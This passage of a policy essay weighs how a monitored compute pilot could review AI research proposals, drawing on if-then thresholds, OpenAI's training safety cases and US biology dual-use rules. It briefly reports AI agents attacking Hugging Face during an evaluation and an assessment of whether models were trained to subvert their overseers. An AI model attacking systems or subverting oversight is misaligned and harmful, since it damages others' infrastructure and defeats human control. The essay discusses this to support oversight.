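This clause would cover the optimiser, however few chips the researcher used. But words such as "significantly" and "materially" refer to effects that the experiment has not yet had. If 100 researchers each proposed a new optimiser, most of the ideas would probably fail, and the reviewers could not reliably pick out the few that mattered. They could restrict all 100 or accept that some large gains would go unrestricted.

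Safety work that also raises capability is an even harder case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare them, came partly from research on making AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into useful commercial chatbots. The clause restricts research by its effect, whatever its purpose, so a strict reviewer might have stopped this work. But a lenient reviewer would give researchers a reason to call any capability experiment safety research.

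For a pilot, reviewers could ask for measurements instead of arguing about how to label the experiment. The researcher would test the model's mathematics and coding before and after the safety training, and stop if the scores rose by more than an agreed amount. This would work reasonably well for a small change to an existing model, but would be less useful for a general method whose benefits might appear only in much larger models.

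The draft is also unclear about improvements made after training. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change the weights, but its commentary calls for the research ban to cover inference algorithms. Whether better software for coordinating AI agents is restricted could therefore depend on which passage a reviewer follows.

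An inspector can check a computing limit by counting chip-hours, but enforcing a limit on research topics takes someone who can read the code and defend a judgement about it. The pilot's reviewers would mostly make such judgements, and some would be wrong, so they need a plan for surprises. The draft would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. A pilot could add a trigger, for example by requiring researchers to stop and report if a model reached its target score with less than half the expected computing.

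### If-then rules

IFP's version of pacing would take effect only once a company's automated research crossed a threshold. IFP leaves CAISI to set the numbers, but it lists information that companies should publish. Some of these measures could become thresholds, such as how often people review the work of AI systems, and how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. Until a company crosses a threshold, the rule places very little burden on it. IFP also hopes that people who disagree about how far automation will go could still agree on what to do if it went that far.

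Automated safety research is a difficult case for this rule. IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety, with similar time limits of five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. Such a project would count towards a threshold based on AI-designed experiments, even though IFP wants companies to move resources to safety research, among other uses. Exempting safety research would bring back the problem of deciding which research qualifies as safety research.

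The thresholds also apply to a whole company, while a pilot's reviewers judge one proposal at a time. Reviewers would learn little about a particular eight-chip experiment from knowing that the applicant's employer has automated half of its research. They could set an if-then rule for the pilot itself, such as requiring a new review if agents start more than a tenth of the jobs in any week.

AI companies also have if-then rules. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks models' ability to improve AI, along with their biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

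Around the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

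Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. A verifiable cluster could solve this, because both sides could agree on the text and rerun the measurement. Perplexity would still not measure the gains from reasoning, which have been a large part of recent progress.

### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI says it is still working towards full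 safety cases, because AI's unpredictable new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The documents would explain how the company intends to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report before senior managers decide, and any one of them can refuse. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

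The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the proposal far better than current practice but worries about its reliance on listing risks, because an argument can address every listed risk and still omit the danger that matters. He doubts that even the complete set of measures would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Feakins and colleagues also find significant limitations in alignment researchers' work on safety cases when they compare it with established safety engineering.

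Outside assessors could find some of the omissions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their overseers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

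A pilot could adopt the dissent report almost unchanged, and a colleague might need only an afternoon to write one for a simple experiment. But OpenAI's safety cases mainly cover what a model might do during and after training. The optimiser experiment could easily pass a safety case like that, because its small models would be harmless and the sandbox might be excellent. The danger would come from other people using the result, so a pilot's safety case would need a separate part on what the experiment might teach them.

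### What happened in biology

For decades, American biologists have had to decide which experiments to allow. Scher and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for work that combined DNA from different organisms. The guidelines barred some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

Formal federal rules on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm, followed in 2012. They applied only to experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven types of effect, such as making an agent more transmissible, more resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. From 2015, universities and other institutions needed their own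 committees to review such work.

A dispute over bird flu research had shown the problem with reviewing experiments only after they are done. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011, when the experiments were already finished, a federal advisory board recommended publishing the work without the details needed to repeat it. The board reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, and both were published in 2012.

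In October 2014, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This stopped about 20 projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when a federal panel began reviewing proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. By early 2023, the panel had reviewed only three projects, and at least two had gone ahead. There seems to be no public count of how many experiments the institutions' committees stopped or changed.

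Critics disagreed about whether the system was too weak or too strict. Some thought the definitions were too narrow. They also objected that the panel worked in secret and saw only what the funding agencies sent it. Many virologists complained that vague rules delayed useful work on vaccines and surveillance. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the lack of a clear standard for when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated".

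A new policy in 2024 divided the research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use work on a longer list of agents, and Category 2 was work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which also needed federal review. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, a presidential order called for replacing it and halting federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

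The small number of reviews could mean that few scientists proposed dangerous work, that the rules discouraged them from applying, or that agencies failed to recognise dangerous work. Published figures don't show which. A pilot should therefore record every proposal, including those that researchers changed or withdrew after an informal warning. It should also send a random sample of the proposals initially sorted as harmless to a full review, to estimate how many dangerous ones the sorting misses.

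Reviewers in biology could start from a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, an advantage that AI reviewers lack when they have to judge whether a harmless-looking change to a training algorithm might be dangerous.

### Why a first pilot would start with dull work

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each one before letting it restart, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments. OpenAI explained in August that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run had to wait while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

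A first pilot could follow a similar order for a different reason. The parties would be testing unfamiliar equipment, so they would want experiments whose correct results they already knew or could easily check. Evaluations of fixed models fit well because the verifier can reproduce every answer. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, also fits well if researchers use a published model and keep the bulky recordings inside the cluster. An interpretability finding might still help train a better model, so it should go through the same review as any other result before it leaves the cluster.

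Reruns of published training are also suitable. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or just under a day on eight H100s. The method is already public, so repeating it reveals nothing new, but it does test checkpoints, power readings and chip-hour accounts on a real training job.

An experiment can be dangerous even if it is classed as an evaluation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which was dangerous because of the tools they had and the network they could reach. The first evaluations should be question-and-answer tests without tools, and reviewers should treat a test of agents like any other experiment with agents.

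But such work tests the verification least. A prover has little reason to cheat on a published benchmark, and the verifier can rerun everything. The pilot could run for six months without a failed check and provide almost no evidence of how well the system would work with secret weights, fast-changing code or a prover with something to gain from cheating. Politicians might still take the clean record as proof that the system was ready for all of these.

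Planted violations would make up for part of this. The parties could also add one difficulty at a time, moving from evaluations to published training runs, then to new but open code, and only later to a secret model. If the rate of failed checks jumped, they would know which change to examine. This would take longer than starting with a mixture, and researchers with urgent safety questions would have to run their experiments elsewhere in the meantime.

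### Five proposals

The five proposals in the table and the decisions on them are invented for illustration, and they assume a 32-chip pilot in its first months. The compute figures use the formula above for training and about a third as many operations per token for answering questions.

| Proposal | Operations | What the rules would say | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the honesty of a published model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 questions, ten times each, without tools | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, inference only | No limit on training applies; the subject is unrestricted | Approve now. The verifier can rerun every answer, and the model cannot act on anything |
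| Repeat the published training of a model with 1.5 billion weights | 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Below the compute limits; no new method | Approve after the evaluations have run smoothly. It tests the checks on training without producing new knowledge |
| Train a published model to admit uncertainty, which may also improve its mathematics | About 10<sup>19</sup> | Below the compute limits; the subject rule depends on the size of the gain | Approve with a condition. The team stops and reports if mathematics or coding scores rise by more than three points |
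| Test an optimiser that might cut training computation by two-thirds | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> over 50 runs | Below the compute limits; restricted by subject | Refuse. Success would be worth about a year of average progress, and anyone could copy it |
| Let 200 AI agents spend two weeks choosing and running their own experiments on detecting deception | Up to 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, in hundreds of small runs | Each run could stay below the compute limits; the purpose is safety; a high degree of automation | Return for changes. The team may reapply with ten agents, no outside connection and a person approving each job |

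Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the third and fourth decisions. The three-point limit is arbitrary, and small tests often vary by that much from one run to the next, so the team would have to measure the normal variation first. A reviewer might argue that the optimiser work would be safer on a monitored cluster than anywhere else, because the researcher needs only eight chips and could rent them after the refusal. An international agreement like MIRI's could make that illegal, but without one the pilot's reviewers would control only their own machines.
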